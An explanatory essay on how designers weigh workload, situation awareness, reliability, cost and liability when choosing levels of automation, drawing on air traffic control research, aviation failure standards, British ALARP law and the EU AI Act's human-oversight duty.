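# Weighing workload, situation awareness, reliability and liability when deciding how much to automate

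## The criteria for choosing how much to automate, and the unanswered question of their weights

Automation means giving a machine all or part of a job that a person used to do. A car, for example, can warn its driver about an obstacle, brake if the driver does not, or do all of the driving. Designers of cockpits, reactor control rooms, infusion pumps and software agents face a similar range of choices. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have debated how much to automate for about half a century. They agree fairly well on the criteria: how the design changes the operator's work, how often the machine errs, how serious the consequences of an error are, what the system costs to build and run, and who is responsible for any harm. They have no generally accepted way to weigh these criteria against each other when some favour more automation and others favour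 less.

How much to automate became a pressing question once engineers could automate almost anything. By 1980, microprocessors had made it possible to automate many cockpit functions. Wiener and Curry argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) that designers should ask whether they should automate a function rather than whether they could.

### One tool, several versions

An air traffic controller, for example, has to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (more at some altitudes). A conflict is a pair of flight paths that will break this rule if nobody intervenes. Without an automated aid, the controller watches the radar display, predicts where the two aircraft will go, thinks of a turn or a climb that will keep them apart, and gives the instruction to a pilot by voice.

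A designer who wants to help with this could build one of four tools. The simplest, called a conflict probe, flags pairs of aircraft that are predicted to come too close to each other. The second also proposes a resolution. The third sends that resolution to the aircraft unless the controller objects in time, and the fourth does all of this with no controller involved.

Each increase in automation brings some benefit. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel's report on American air traffic automation, describes a simulation by Brian Hilburn in which experienced controllers handled a sector of Amsterdam airspace with no aid, with conflict detection, and with detection plus a suggested resolution. Workload, measured by eye movements, heart rate variability and the controllers' own ratings, rose with traffic and fell with each added level of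 aid. Homola's *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (2008) compared controllers working by hand, controllers using an interactive tool, and an algorithm resolving conflicts alone, at then-current traffic levels and at two and three times those levels. Automation significantly reduced workload and significantly improved safety and efficiency, particularly in heavier traffic. The controllers generally found the algorithm's resolutions acceptable.

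These findings describe routine performance, which is how well the human and machine do together while the automation works as intended. The worry is about failure performance, which is how well the human copes when the automation fails or errs. The National Research Council panel reduced that worry to a comparison of two times.

$$\text{safety margin} = \text{time available to recover} - \text{time needed to recover}$$

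More automation can reduce the time available for recovery and increase the time needed. A tool that raises the capacity of the airspace will often let more aircraft into it, and when aircraft fly closer together, a controller has less time to act and fewer safe solutions to choose from. A controller who has been watching a machine decide also knows less about the traffic and has had less practice at separating it, so recovery takes longer. The extra capacity that airlines want is therefore also one of the things that reduces the margin.

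Nobody on the panel could say how large the effect is. The members called their recovery-time curve plausible but hypothetical, and they acknowledged that some tools only smooth out local bunching of aircraft, which adds capacity without adding density. So each added level of automation does not necessarily shrink the margin. A designer would want to know at which level the margin starts to shrink, and how much added capacity would justify losing a given number of seconds.

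### Stages, levels and degree

Most of the vocabulary for describing such tools comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The paper splits the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For the conflict tool, these correspond to picking up the aircraft on radar, projecting their paths and spotting the conflict, choosing the turn or climb, and transmitting the instruction. A design can be highly automated at one stage and manual at the next, as when a probe predicts conflicts with no human help and then leaves the controller to think of a solution.

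Within a stage, the level of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from fully manual to fully automatic. The usual measure is a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. In the version that the National Research Council printed, the computer gives no help at level 1, "suggests one alternative" at level 4, "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" at level 6, and "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human" at level 10.

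The steps on this scale are uneven. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, so nothing happens when a controller is too busy to respond. At level 6 the computer goes ahead if the controller doesn't respond, which is a bigger change than the step from level 3 (a few options) to level 4 (one). Above level 6 the human has no say over the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the computer reports afterwards always, on request, or when it "decides to".

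The panel also thought the scale suited the selection of actions better than any other stage. For acquiring information, its members instead counted features such as filtering data, attaching confidence estimates to them and cross-checking sensors. For carrying out an action, they saw only two settings, manual and automatic. They warned that the levels are qualitative, so level 8 does not mean twice as much automation as level 4.

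Researchers who want to compare whole designs therefore use a cruder measure, the degree of automation, which combines stage and level. A later stage or a higher level counts as more automation. The measure is ordinal, so it ranks designs without showing how far apart they are. This works as long as one design is ahead on at least one dimension and behind on neither. It can't rank a fully automatic conflict probe against a modest tool that offers the controller a menu of resolutions, because the probe has the higher level and the menu belongs to the later stage.

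### What automation does to the operator

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made the effects on human performance their primary criteria for judging a design. There are four of them.

Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity to meet it. It can be expressed simply as the ratio of the time a task requires to the time available. If traffic demands forty seconds of thought and talk in every minute, a tool that finds the resolutions can lower the ratio by removing some of those seconds. But computer aid does not always reduce workload. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and cockpits, cites an experiment in which performance was worse with computer aid. The operators still made the decisions themselves, then also had to check the computer's.

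Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the system and its surroundings, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Automation can erode it because people keep better track of changes they make themselves than of changes another agent makes. The National Research Council panel concluded from the evidence that displaying what the machine is doing only partly solves this, since making an active choice seems to help people remember the system's state. Bainbridge noted that operators who run a plant by hand may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from an automatic controller at a moment's notice has no time to do this. But some automation can improve situation awareness. A display that combines scattered data into a projected flight path automates analysis and may leave an air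 traffic controller understanding the traffic better than before.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. It arises because people who watch for rare events gradually demand stronger evidence before they react, so they miss more of those events or catch them late. The effect is worst when the operator has other tasks to do. In the panel's example, a sensor fault silently degraded a cruise ship's satellite navigation, and the ship drifted slowly off course until it ran aground off Nantucket. The crew did not consult other sources of position information that would have revealed the error. By this definition, a person who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails is not necessarily complacent, so diagnosing complacency requires some estimate of the machine's reliability.

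Skill loss is the decay of an ability through disuse. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with a minimum of actions, while an inexperienced operator overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. The timing and size of each correction are among the first refinements to go without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. A flight training manager told Wiener and Curry that good first officers with only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 had become inactive or complacent by the time they returned to the older Boeing 707 to train for command, and that the airline had doubled part of their training as a result. At that time, no accident report had named lost proficiency as a contributing cause.

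Which skill decays also matters. Controllers have lost some skill at gathering and entering data by hand, and the National Research Council panel saw no harm in that. The panel was more concerned about tools that suggest how to resolve conflicts, because controllers who rely on them may lose the ability to resolve conflicts unaided, as they would have to during an outage.

The best known of the ironies in Bainbridge's title is that designers automate a process partly because they regard people as unreliable, then keep a person on hand for the situations the automation cannot manage. Those situations are almost by definition abnormal and call for unusual actions, so the person taking over ought to have more skill and a lighter workload than average. But the automation has taken away the daily work that would have maintained that skill. Bainbridge added that the first generation of operators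 hides the problem because they learned the job by hand, and their successors will not have that knowledge. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training humans.

The National Research Council panel instead recommended designing systems so that recovery does not depend on skills that are likely to decay. Skill loss matters little where designers can do this, but it is hard to do in an aircraft or a busy airspace sector, where nobody can switch the process off.

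### Reliability, consequences, money and law

The secondary criteria in the 2000 model concern the machine and its setting. They are reliability, the consequences of wrong actions, ease of integration, the tradeoff between efficiency and safety, financial cost, and liability. The paper develops these criteria unevenly, and first mentions integration, financial cost and liability in a footnote.

Reliability sounds like a single number and is not. The National Research Council panel worked through a warning system that catches 999 hazards out of 1,000 and sounds falsely on 5.9 percent of the occasions when there is no hazard. Suppose a real hazard is present on one occasion in 1,000. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is then

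$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.001}{0.999 \times 0.001 + 0.059 \times 0.999} \approx 0.017$$

or about one alarm in sixty. By its detection rate the device is superb. To the controller it is wrong nearly every time it sounds, and a controller who starts ignoring it is responding sensibly to experience, with possibly fatal results. A poor ratio of true to false alarms does not settle the matter against a device, however. Pilots complained constantly about false alarms from the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew that is flying towards terrain, and yet Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain after its introduction in 1974.

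The harm caused by a wrong action can differ greatly between tasks that look alike. When a computer hands an aircraft over from one controller to the next, the result is predictable and a mistake does little damage. But if it sends a new course to a cockpit, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, which could cause a collision.

Integration is how well the new automation fits the equipment and procedures around it. When the panel did its work, airliners already carried flight management computers that could fly very efficient paths, but the National Research Council noted that the air traffic system could not accommodate them, so much of the capability the airlines had bought went unused.

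Efficiency and safety are both reasons to automate, but they can favour different designs. In 1980 a 3 percent saving in fuel could raise the profits of one large American airline by 23 percent, according to an analysis that Wiener and Curry cited. Savings like that create strong pressure to choose the efficient option even when its effect on safety is uncertain. Automation also has costs, which include buying the equipment, maintaining it and training people to use it. If Bainbridge was right about training, that cost grows as the automation improves, and a business case that counts automation as a saving on skilled labour has probably left out some of it.

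Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. An accident at Denver shows how automation might shift it. A Texas International DC-9 had reached about 150 knots on its take-off run when a false stall warning shook the control column. The instruments looked normal, but the crew had a split second to decide and abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and some passengers were hurt. Wiener and Curry remarked that if the decision to stop or go had been automatic, it would have rested with "some distant software designer". They were writing about safety and did not discuss the law, but if the decision moves from the captain to the manufacturer, legal responsibility may move with it. Airlines and manufacturers would probably view that change differently.

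### The missing weights

The conflict tool could be built at level 4 or level 6. To use invented figures, the level 6 version might cut workload by a further third and let the sector handle a fifth more aircraft, but controllers might take ten seconds longer to recover when it fails. All the criteria above are relevant to this choice, but none settles it, because the labels "primary" and "secondary" give only the order in which to consider the criteria, not how many seconds of recovery time a fifth more traffic is worth.

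Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered a procedure for working through the criteria, but acknowledged that they had not said how a designer should weigh the benefits of a given type and level of automation against its drawbacks. They suggested that formal models might help.

The criteria are hard to weigh against one another, partly because they come in different units and fall on different people: the controller carries the workload, the airline collects the fuel savings and the passengers bear the risk. Routine benefits arrive every day, but failures are rare enough that a designer may have little data on them. The criteria also affect one another. Raising reliability is good in itself, but it makes failures rarer, which encourages complacency and deprives operators of practice. A method that scored reliability, complacency and skill loss separately and added up the results could easily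 count one change several times, as a benefit under reliability and as a harm under the other two.

An older list suggests that choosing the criteria is itself a kind of weighting. According to Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, the researcher Elwyn Edwards named five criteria in 1977 for choosing automation: engineering feasibility, cost benefit, reliability, accuracy and commercial competition. None of the five concerns the operator. This is strange, because in the same article Edwards complained that designers made "little or no systematic attempt" to fit automatic systems to human abilities and limits. He then posed seven questions for designers, most of which concern the pilot. One is what happens to manual skill with only occasional practice, and another is whether control suffers when an equipment failure suddenly brings the pilot back into the loop. The five criteria may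 describe how manufacturers actually chose, and the seven questions what Edwards wished they would ask, although Gawron presents both as his advice.

The 2000 model reversed the emphasis. It put human performance first, moved money to the footnote, added liability, and dropped commercial competition and engineering feasibility. Dropping feasibility fits Wiener and Curry's view that technology makes automation possible but is not a goal, and the National Research Council panel's advice that the availability of a computer is no reason to use one. An airline's finance department might prefer the earlier list and a controllers' union the later one, but neither list provides a way to settle a disagreement between them.

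People still have to settle such disagreements, and in 1998 the National Research Council panel did so without assigning weights. It recommended that, for tasks with substantial uncertainty and risk, automation of decisions go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4), unless the design prevents the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork. Under that recommendation, the conflict tool would normally only give advice. Ten years later, Homola found that full automation helped most when traffic was two and three times as heavy as controllers were then handling. The two positions are compatible because the panel was mainly guarding against failures, while Homola was measuring performance with a working algorithm. But a designer who accepts both still has to decide how much routine benefit to give up for protection against a rare failure.

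There are four main views about how to decide how much to automate. The first is that designers should set limits that every design must meet, whatever its other advantages, and then choose among the designs that pass. The second is that they should convert every consequence into a common unit, usually money, and pick the design with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. The third is that they should score each design separately on each criterion, and that whoever decides must state the weights openly. The fourth is that choosing a level of automation is the wrong problem, and that designers would do better to redesign the work that the person and the machine do together.

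## First view: set limits first and choose within them

People who hold the first view would begin by setting a limit on how long a controller may take to recover. They would reject every version of the conflict tool that leads to a longer recovery and compare the rest on capacity and cost, without first deciding how many seconds of recovery time a fifth more traffic is worth.

One argument for setting limits first is that the gains from automation can be easier to measure than the harms. An airline can see its fuel savings in its accounts every month. The harm from a controller who cannot take over may appear once in ten years, and until then it is an estimate, which anyone defending a budget can argue is too high. If both go into one calculation, the measured gain will tend to outweigh the estimated harm even when the harm is greater, whereas a limit set before anyone proposes a design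 is harder to relax.

A deeper argument is that the other criteria depend on human performance. Any estimate of how often the conflict tool will contribute to a collision assumes that the controller catches some share of its errors. If the tool has left the controller unable to catch them, the estimate is wrong, and so is every comparison that uses it. So it makes sense to check whether the controller can still do the job before calculating anything.

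### The 2000 procedure

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built something close to this view into their model. They called human performance a primary criterion, not a limit, but in their procedure designers use it to narrow the options before they consider reliability or cost.

The designer first decides which of the four stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. For the conflict tool, that might mean high automation for tracking aircraft and predicting conflicts, and level 6 for choosing the resolution. The designer then evaluates how this combination affects the controller's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. If the effects are bad, the designer changes the level or the stage and evaluates the design again. If they are acceptable, the designer applies the secondary criteria, mainly reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. If these lead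 to a change in the levels, the designer has to check the human effects again, because approving resolutions is a different job from vetoing them.

In the paper's example, human performance criteria limit the choice to levels 4 through 6. Level 7 is excluded, however cheap or fast it may be, and the secondary criteria determine which of the three levels to use. An error-prone tool whose errors are dangerous would favor level 4, while a very reliable one might justify level 6.

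A limit on human performance can set a minimum level of automation as well as a maximum. For example, a controller in heavy traffic may be too busy to work safely with a tool that only lists options.

The limits are hard to set. As the level of automation rises, workload usually falls and situation awareness often gets worse. To call level 6 acceptable and level 7 unacceptable, someone has to decide how much loss of awareness to accept for a given reduction in workload, and the procedure has no rule for that. The first step therefore already includes some of the weighing that is supposed to wait for the secondary criteria.

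### The burden of proof

The paper's central argument concerns high-risk functions in which the design relies on a person to take over when the machine fails. No machine will handle every decision correctly in a setting as open as air traffic, so someone will eventually have to step in. When decisions are highly automated, that person loses awareness, vigilance and practice, as Bainbridge had described, and becomes worse at stepping in, so the design weakens the safeguard it relies on. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that such a design is suspect, though not always wrong, and that the designer must prove it will not cause these problems.

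They left open what would count as proof. A designer could put controllers in a simulator, let the tool run faultlessly for some hours, and then make it miss a conflict. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, similarly requires developers to test automated systems in their failure modes as well as in normal operation, under its 2003 *Human Factors Design Standard*. But people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they probably watch more closely than they would in the second year of uneventful service, and a trial of a few days cannot reproduce the effect of years without practice. Designers may therefore be unable to meet a strict standard of proof, while a lax one would rule out very little automation.

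Who bears the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because that side loses by default. An opponent could object that the argument gives more weight to deaths that automation causes than to deaths it would have prevented. Controllers working by hand also make mistakes, and nobody has to show each year that the manual system is safe. The best reply is that the manual system has a long record, while the new one has only its designer's predictions. That reply weakens as the automation builds its own record, and weakens further if traffic grows beyond the levels in the manual record.

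The argument also has exceptions, which follow from its premises. High automation is acceptable if a wrong decision does little harm, as with the routine transfer of an aircraft from one controller to the next. If a person has no time to respond, keeping them in the decision protects nobody. When instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core automatically, because an operator could not be relied on to act in time. This automation covers only the first moments. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and the operators have to make sure it stays cool.

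Automatic ground-collision avoidance, developed for combat aircraft, is a second case of this kind. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. A pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn can't approve anything, so a system that waited for approval would fail in the cases it was built for. Its developers at the US Air Force and NASA also worked with limits, ranking doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. A version that saved more aircraft by interrupting low-level flying more often would have broken the second requirement, and pilots would probably have switched it off.

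The last exception covers systems that do not need a human as backup, so it does no harm if nobody is able to take over. A passenger lift, for example, can stop and hold still when something goes wrong. Such a system must detect its own faults and reach a safe state without help. This is a demanding requirement, and an airliner at cruising height cannot meet it by stopping, as a lift can.

### Air traffic control and the level 4 ceiling

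For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation for low-risk decisions and, as long as the tools were reliable, for acquiring and analysing information. For high-risk decisions they went no higher than level 4, at which the system suggests a single option. The National Research Council panel had set the same limit two years earlier, but the two recommendations are not independent, since Parasuraman and Wickens were among the editors of the panel's report.

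They also allowed for designers who go above level 4 anyway. In that case they advised keeping execution partly manual, so that a controller has to do something, such as press a key, before the machine's instruction goes to the aircraft. The key press takes only a second or two and gives the controller a last chance to catch an error, such as an instruction for the wrong flight. It is uncertain how many errors this would catch. A controller who has pressed the key five hundred times without finding anything wrong has little reason to check carefully the next time, and that kind of complacency is one of the things the procedure is supposed to limit.

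The FAA adopted the ceiling in a 2003 standard, writing that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should not go further than suggesting a preferred alternative. It cited the National Research Council report as its source, so the panel, the paper and the standard amount to nearly one judgment rather than three separate endorsements.

The FAA made this ceiling a recommendation, using "should", but used the binding "shall" for some broader limits. Automated systems must not remove the user from command. They also must not rely so much on automation, or on skills that automation has degraded, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or run the system by hand. The FAA also recommends that automation not be able to veto the user's actions unless the user has too little time to decide. The same exception justifies the reactor's automatic shutdown.

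Not all of these limits have lasted. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a new chapter on automation for a later edition of the standard. Their checklist of changes assigns no number in the new chapter to the ceiling on high-risk tasks, the rule about command or the rule about recovering by hand, although they set some of the old material aside for other documents. The draft still says that decision aids should assist human decision makers and not replace them. In a smaller but perhaps more telling change, Cardosi and colleagues added "without a proportionate gain" to the 2016 edition's rule that automation should not increase the demands on the user's thinking. This turns the limit into a trade-off, and the draft gives no method for judging what is proportionate.

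### Failure targets for aircraft

The best-known numerical limits in aviation apply to equipment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a final rule of 27 August 2024, revised the requirements for systems on large aircraft. Under the current wording, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". Less severe failures may be more frequent.

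The numbers for these terms come from the FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, not from the rule. NIST, the American standards institute, dates the current version of the guidance to 30 August 2024.

| Failure condition | Effect, in outline | Required probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths of many on board, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
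| Hazardous | Workload or distress so great that the crew may not do their tasks accurately | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant increase in the crew's workload | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |

The figure of one in a billion has a simple origin. Older records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them:

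$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

According to the guidance material, the figure of one hundred was arbitrary. It let engineers judge one system without waiting for an analysis of the whole aircraft. The FAA's draft *System Design and Analysis* (2022) also describes its methods as acceptable but not the only ones, and as a supplement to engineering judgment.

The ban on single failures is a purer limit than the numerical one. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a part will fail only once in a trillion hours, it may not let an aircraft depend on that part alone. The rule is sensible if such calculations sometimes go badly wrong for reasons the engineers did not think of, though it looks wasteful to anyone who trusts them. The first view objects to adding everything up for the same reason.

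The human limits are still needed when equipment has its own limits, because the severity of a failure depends on what the crew can do about it. If pilots are expected to recover from a failure, it counts as less severe and is allowed to happen more often. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS software could push the nose down automatically. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it. That rating did not trigger the ban on single failures, and MCAS relied on one sensor. After two crashes that killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing had applied the numerical limits to a failure whose severity it had underestimated. An evaluation of human performance in realistic failures,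 which the 2000 procedure puts first, might have caught this error.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines a limit with a trade-off. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and treat the two phrases as the same test.

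The meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The employer may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a formula, with $C$ for the cost of the precaution, $B$ for the value of the harm it would prevent and $D$ for the disproportion factor, the employer may decline when

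$$C > D \times B, \qquad D > 1.$$

If cost and benefit were weighed evenly, $D$ would be 1. The courts have never set a value for $D$, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. Suppose an independent display for checking a control room's automatic controller would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million. The operator could decline to install it if $D$ were 2, but would have to install it if $D$ were 10.

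The Executive set upper and lower limits for this test in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is intolerable in almost all circumstances, however large the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, regulators do not usually ask for further improvements. Between those limits, the employer has to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk.

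The Act also places the burden of proof on the accused, who must prove in a prosecution that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Parasuraman and colleagues make a similar demand of designers, but the law also names a test for meeting it. That test requires an operator to add the display if the cost is not grossly disproportionate, but it doesn't establish whether level 4 or level 6 automation carries the lower risk.

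### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a limit based on what a person must be able to do, rather than on a failure rate or level of automation. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output.

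None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as many of those for hiring or border control, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the duty only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers said they postponed the duty because late technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In civil aviation the duty works indirectly, because Article 2 of the same regulation requires certain implementing rules on AI safety components to take the Act's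 requirements into account.

Most of Article 14's requirements depend on circumstances. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the abilities listed above must be provided "as appropriate and proportionate". A conflict tool at level 4, 5 or 6 could probably meet these requirements because the controller can refuse the resolution, but a tool at level 10 could not. Levels 7 to 9 are debatable, since a stop button might count as oversight even where the controller has no say over individual actions.

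One paragraph of the European Commission text is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rules out everything above level 5 on the ten-point scale, because a lack of objection can never count as approval. The text makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where national or European law may treat double verification as disproportionate.

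The weakness of an oversight duty is that it assumes people can do the oversight it requires. A provider can supply a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and the overseer may still stop checking after a few months without errors. For the duty to work as a limit based on human performance, someone has to measure whether overseers catch the system's mistakes, which is harder than showing that they could have caught them.

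### Weights inside the limits

Setting a limit is a way of weighing, because somebody has to choose where it lies. Under the aircraft targets, for example, permitted failures must be a hundred times rarer with each step up in severity. If the aim were to allow the same expected harm from each class, this would treat a catastrophic failure as a hundred times as bad as a hazardous one and ten thousand times as bad as a major one. Regulators do not present the figures as weights, but they will act as weights when a designer decides where to spend money on reliability.

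The implied price of a limit can be calculated. Let $V(L)$ be the greatest benefit available from any design that meets the limit $L$. Economists call the extra benefit from relaxing the limit slightly its shadow price:

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta L}$$

Suppose controllers must be able to recover within 20 seconds, and the best tool that meets this limit lets a sector handle 30 aircraft. A limit of 21 seconds would allow a different tool that lets the sector handle 33, so keeping the limit at 20 gives up three aircraft for one second of recovery time. In a quieter sector, the same limit may sacrifice no capacity, because raising it to 21 would not allow a better tool. A uniform limit therefore gives up very different amounts of capacity per second of recovery time in different sectors, and what is given up for one second in one sector might have gained several seconds in another.

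Defenders of limits can accept all this, because their case is about who does the weighing and when. A regulator who sets the recovery time in public, before any particular tool is on sale, has less reason to bias the answer than a project team with a delivery date. This is a good reason to set limits on the things project teams are most tempted to discount, but it does not help the regulator choose between 20 seconds and 21.

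Limits can also exclude every option. In 2003 the FAA stated that functions shall be automated only if this improves performance "without reducing human involvement". At the start of the same chapter, it had defined automation as a device that performs a function a human used to perform, so the requirement, taken literally, forbids almost everything it was meant to regulate. Cardosi and colleagues dropped the phrase, and under their draft, automation need only improve performance by supporting the users' tasks.

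Reasonable limits can also conflict. At three times the traffic of 2008, a limit on workload might require the automatic resolution that Homola found so helpful, while the level 4 ceiling would forbid it. Often the right answer is that no acceptable design exists at that level of traffic, so the airspace should take fewer aircraft, and air traffic managers already cap the number of flights in a sector. That answer is less convincing where demand can't be turned away, as in an emergency department, and somebody has to relax one of the limits. A fixed order of priority, like the one for ground-collision avoidance, settles such cases in advance, but it is an extreme weighting because the smallest breach of the higher limit outweighs any gain on the lower one.

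When several designs pass, the limits can't be used to choose between them. In the example from the 2000 paper, levels 4, 5 and 6 are all acceptable for human performance, but this doesn't settle whether any extra capacity at level 6 is worth the greater damage it may do when the tool is wrong. A pass also doesn't show the margin, so a tool that meets the recovery limit by one second is rated the same as one that meets it by ten. The British test avoids this by requiring further improvement inside the limit, but deciding how much further requires comparing costs with benefits.

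## Second view: convert every consequence into one expected cost

People who hold the second view would make that comparison from the start, by choosing the version of the conflict tool with the lowest expected cost. They would count a longer recovery time against a design to the extent that it makes a collision more likely, and value extra capacity at whatever the airlines would pay for it.

The main argument for this approach is that designers put a price on safety whether they mean to or not. A uniform limit on recovery time sets a different price in each sector. An authority could therefore relax the limit where cutting a second costs a lot in lost capacity, tighten it where cutting a second costs little, and perhaps get both more traffic and fewer accidents. Expected cost applies the same price in every sector and also gives the authority a way to choose between 20 and 21 seconds. It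 would shorten the recovery time until cutting another second cost more in lost capacity than it saved in accidents.

### Who should watch for failures

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) applied this idea to the narrow question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method resembles signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a real signal from noise.

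Let $p$ be the prior probability of failure, which is the chance that something has failed before anybody looks. The miss rate $m$ is the share of real failures that the observer overlooks, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of normal occasions on which the observer reports a failure anyway. If a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, then

$$\text{expected cost} = p\,m\,M + (1-p)\,f\,F.$$

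The designer calculates the expected cost for the human and for the machine, and gives the job to whichever has the lower total. Sheridan and Parasuraman also count the benefits of correct decisions. The formula includes those benefits if $M$ is the whole difference between missing a failure and catching it, and $F$ is the whole difference between raising a false alarm and correctly doing nothing.

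Suppose that one check in 1,000 finds a real failure waiting, so $p = 0.001$. A human inspector misses 10 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal checks. A machine misses only 2 percent but raises a false alarm on 5 percent. Over a million checks there are 1,000 real failures, of which the human misses 100 and the machine 20. The human raises 9,990 false alarms and the machine 49,950. Choosing the machine therefore avoids 80 misses at the price of 39,960 extra false alarms, or about 500 for each miss. In general, when the machine misses less and raises more false alarms, it is the cheaper choice if

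$$\frac{M}{F} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{f_{\text{machine}} - f_{\text{human}}}{m_{\text{human}} - m_{\text{machine}}} = 999 \times \frac{0.04}{0.08} \approx 500.$$

If a false alarm wastes one minute of a technician's time, a miss has to cost more than about eight hours of that time. Missing a cracked turbine blade certainly costs more than that, while missing a worn printer roller probably doesn't. So a designer can often decide with only a rough idea of the costs. If the machine had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, the designer wouldn't need to estimate costs.

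The answer is more sensitive to how common failures are. If one check in 100 finds a failure, the threshold drops from about 500 to about 50, and if one in 10,000 does, it rises to about 5,000. The two detectors could therefore suit different jobs in an old plant than in a new one. The cost of a false alarm is also easy to underestimate, because it includes both the wasted minute and any failure a technician later misses after learning to ignore the alarm.

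A designer can often use both the machine and the person as observers. *Systems with Human Monitors* applies signal detection analysis to a machine that alerts a person, who then checks the data. It found that the system's performance depends heavily on how the person's strategy interacts with the machine's alarm setting. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the machine its best balance of detections and false alarms, which is not the best setting for the machine and person together.

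The example of the inspector and the machine above also illustrates this point. Suppose their errors are independent. The plant could act only when both report a failure, or when either does.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cheapest when one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.10 | 0.01 | Never cheapest |
| Machine alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | About 505 to 527 false alarms |
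| Act only if both report a failure | 0.118 | 0.0005 | Fewer than about 505 false alarms |
| Act if either reports a failure | 0.002 | 0.0595 | More than about 527 false alarms |

On these figures, using both a human and a machine nearly always has a lower expected cost than using either alone. But the table leaves out the expense of having both, and its assumption that their errors are independent is optimistic. The same poor reading can mislead both, which is why *Systems with Human Monitors* treats their information as partly correlated. A person who knows that a machine is also watching may also look less carefully, which would raise the human miss rate above 0.10.

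### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that their method could also compare different modes of automation. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) worked out the probabilities for a car whose computer detects the vehicle ahead slowing sharply while the driver does nothing. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself.

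The warning and automatic braking versions use the same sensors, so they detect the same share of emergencies. A warning prevents an accident only if the driver responds properly, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents. Both versions also mistake safe situations for emergencies equally often, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

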